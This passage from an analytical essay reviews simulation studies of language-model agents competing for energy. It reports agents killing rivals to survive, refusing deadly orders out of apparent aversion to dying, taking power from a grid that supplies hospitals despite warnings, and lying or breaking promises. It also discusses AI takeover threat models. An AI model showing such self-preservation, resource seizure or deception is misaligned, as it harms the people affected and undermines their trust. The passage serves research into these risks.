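The paper's summary reports attack rates above 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level. It also concludes that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so each may be based on as few as six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence about a game and in one of six with it. Chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

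The prompt gave the agents no goal, but told them that they would die without energy and that they could "attack and kill other agents" to get it. Some attackers gave survival as their reason, and one apologised to its victim. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models absorbed survival instincts from human writing. They may be right, but then the attacks would not reflect an instrumental incentive, because the agents had no further goal that staying alive could serve.

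The sentence about a game did not change how much energy an attack would yield. If it did lower GPT-4o's attack rate, the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating how people behave in different kinds of story. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without the sentence.

Another test did set a task, to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, even with the poison. An agent that valued its survival only as a means of getting the treasure would have tried to cross, because staying behind was certain to fail. The refusals therefore suggest an aversion to dying, or to a deadly order, more than reasoning about how to complete the task.

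### Taking power from hospitals

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) presents a test similar to the dam example. Four copies of a language model must survive 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a small shared battery, give each other power, or take ten units at a time from a city's grid. The prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it is "a major ethical violation".

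In the scarce version, each of the four agents starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to survive. The battery holds 10 units, just enough for all four to survive if each draws 2.5. In the plentiful version, each starts with 30 units and needs no more. Mohammadi and Yavari ran each version ten times with each of 11 models. For eight of the models, the table shows the average number of times per run that the four agents together took power from the grid.

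| Model | Plentiful | Scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 |

Scarcity made a statistically significant difference in five of the 11 models, but it only partly explains why the models took power. Several models took power more than 15 times a run when they already had over twice what they needed. Under scarcity, four visits to the grid, one for each agent, would have more than covered the shortage of 10 units. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agents made 36 visits and took 360 units.

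One possible reason is that the prompt gave the agents the goal of surviving "by maintaining your personal power", which a model could interpret as an instruction to collect power. Another is the behaviour Bostrom describes, where an agent with a limited goal keeps using resources to make success a little more certain. The results fit both explanations.

Nobody punishes the agents in this test, so c is close to zero, and the city has nothing to trade with them, so g is zero. An indifferent agent comparing v − c with g should therefore take power from the grid whenever it has any use for it. This means the experiment mainly tests how much weight each model gives to the warning about hospitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave it a great deal of weight. Its agents almost never took power from the grid under scarcity, although only 45% of them survived. They could all have survived by sharing the battery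 equally, but they failed to coordinate.

Adding a few lines to the prompt changed the results considerably. When Mohammadi and Yavari told the agents that they feel guilty after using the grid and connected to the group after sharing, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average under scarcity fell from 36.0 to 8.5, and Qwen 2.5 72B's fell from 31.3 to 20.8. Qwen's average fell further, to 6.9, when the agents instead received a message about their guilt after each theft. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrain such models, but it also means that the original rates depend on the prompt as well as the model, and another prompt might have produced very different ones.

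### Trade that nobody asked for

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, looked for trade among agents that had no instructions to trade. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents from the GPT or DeepSeek model families. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus a little for each step of thinking, and dropped out if it reached zero. Agents could create more energy only by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles a day, which yielded 14, 22 or 34 units. They could also talk, vote and give each other energy.

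In a separate trial without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but no energy. In the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles, they made 86 transfers, although no transfers took place in two of them. Of these transfers, 34 went to agents that would otherwise have had too little energy for the next day's charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient survived it. Some transfers were loans that the borrower repaid.

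In half of the main worlds, the agents elected one agent to hand out the puzzles. The winners gave themselves more of the puzzles, and inequality was higher than in worlds where a computer assigned them at random. Some candidates offered puzzles in return for votes. One promised a supporter a puzzle, won the election, gave all three puzzles to other agents, and later admitted breaking the promise.

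Zhang and Shang also tried to separate the effect of wording from the effect of real consequences. In four worlds, they removed the instruction to survive. The agents made 14 transfers that kept another agent going, compared with 12 in four matching worlds with the instruction. In another four worlds, they kept the instruction but made energy meaningless, so that agents could see and transfer it but never dropped out. Transfers fell from 41 to 1.

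This is the best evidence in these studies that language models respond to what a resource can do for them, not only to how a prompt describes it. The evidence is still weak, because nearly all of the fall came from two GPT worlds. The agents also kept competing for puzzles after energy had become meaningless, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of work. They may have wanted to solve the puzzles for their own sake or been imitating human politics.

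The agents could exclude one another from work or break promises, but they could not take energy by force, so their transfers don't show that they would choose trade over theft.

### Scarcity, deception and selfish instructions

Other simulations from 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI traders short of stock had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a message that the study classed as misaligned. When other AI models did the classifying, the figure fell to between 1.3 and 1.4, an increase that could be due to chance. The data don't show whether the traders misled their partners to get goods or stopped checking their facts under pressure.

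In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents share a living environment that they can use up. When agents could see their neighbours, they attacked more often, yet more of the environment survived and more agents coexisted. Agents that could see the state of the environment used it up more slowly and lied less. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites an earlier test, GovSim, in which most groups of language models failed to preserve a renewable resource. This can happen even if no agent wants to take from others, since each may misjudge how much the group can use.

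*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) prompted three models to write strategies that were either selfish or good for the group, then let more successful strategies spread. In larger groups, the selfish strategies came to dominate. The selfishness came from the prompts, not from the models' reasoning about incentives, but the result supports the concern behind Ely and Szentes's model that selection can favour agents that keep more for themselves, whether or not they have a reason to.

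The models in the studies by Masumori and Ikegami and by Mohammadi and Yavari date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates of attacking and sharing are a poor guide to current systems, particularly since models from the same company could differ so much.

### Data centres and household electricity

Competition for electricity between computers and households is already a political issue. The firms buying electricity for computers are run by people, so their behaviour shows whether computing and households need the same inputs, but it is not evidence of what an AI would want.

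A data centre can raise or lower household bills. Suppose a utility spends $60 million a year on its network and sells 600,000 megawatt-hours, so it charges $100 per megawatt-hour for the network. If a data centre buys another 300,000 megawatt-hours and the existing lines can carry them, the network charge falls to about $67. If the utility has to spend another $45 million a year on new lines and spreads the total evenly across all sales, the charge rises to about $117. The data centre's demand may also raise the price of the electricity itself when there are too few power stations, as in the earlier example of engineers and an AI bidding for the same energy. Households are better protected if the data centre has to pay for the lines it needs.

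Residents of many US towns have opposed new data centres, and some local votes have gone against the projects. Opponents often complain about electricity bills and water use.

This opposition shows that many people see electricity and water as resources they share with data centres, and that some will use the law to keep them, though it doesn't establish that data centres raised anyone's bills. A town can protect itself by refusing a building permit, which a tenant outbid for electricity cannot do. But this protection depends on firms obeying the law, and most models of an AI taking control assume that the AI would not.

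### Assumptions still without a test

The laboratory games give fairly good support to the assumption that people take less when they gain less from taking. But they leave out the two conditions that matter most for a powerful AI. Neither side could learn to do without the other in any of the games described here. And except in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, the loser of a fight could start again in the next period.

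The experiments with language models vary how scarce energy is, but hardly vary the losses from conflict or the value of trade with people. They also provide little evidence about insatiable goals or patience, since most of the agents had no goal or the goal of surviving for a short time.

*You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a design that comes closer to the choice between trade and theft. It places 100 agents in a version of Sugarscape where half need mostly sugar and half need mostly spice, so they have to trade to survive. Either side can break a deal after agreeing to it, but the two sides need each other equally throughout. A more direct test would give an agent a task, such as calculating pi, and a supplier it could either pay or rob. The experimenter could make the agent steadily less dependent on the supplier and see whether it stopped paying when v − c exceeded g. Even that result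 would be hard to interpret if the agent could tell it was in an experiment.
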